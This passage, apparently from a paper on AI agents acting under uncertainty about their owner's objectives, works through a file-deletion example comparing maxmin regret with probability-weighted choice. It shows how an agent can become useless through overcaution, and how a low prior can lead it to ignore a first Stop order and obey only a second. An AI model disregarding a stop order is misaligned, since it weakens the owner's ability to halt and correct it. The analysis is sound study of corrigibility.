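These limits follow from the earlier condition for free questions, so the designer can include more extreme objectives before the agent freezes if the owner answers more reliably. The majority of five independent answers is wrong about 0.9 percent of the time, so with Hold in its set the agent would ask five times if each question lowered the payoff by less than about 2.3. Under maxmin, the agent already stops in case B without Hold, and adding objectives cannot make it more willing to ask.

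Almost any action is disastrous under some objective someone could describe. For example, any duplicate might be under legal hold. If Hold is in a bare set, the largest regret is 1,000 for deleting a duplicate, 100 for asking and 3 for stopping, so the agent leaves every duplicate alone and is useless to its owner.

If the agent assigns probabilities to the candidates, one that is too unlikely to affect its ordinary work can still make it obey an order to stop. Suppose the agent gives Hold a probability of one in a thousand for each duplicate, and asking a question lowers the payoff by 1. Deleting is then worth 2.0 on average and asking 1.6, so the agent deletes duplicates as instructed. If the owner says Stop, the probability of Hold rises to about 0.9 percent and the average value of deleting falls to −6.0, so the agent obeys.

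The exact probability matters, though. At one in ten thousand, the agent ignores the first Stop and obeys only the second. The designer cannot determine which figure to use from the owner's instructions about duplicates, and there may be dangers nobody has thought to include. A binding order to stop would protect the files in either case, if the owner gives it in time.
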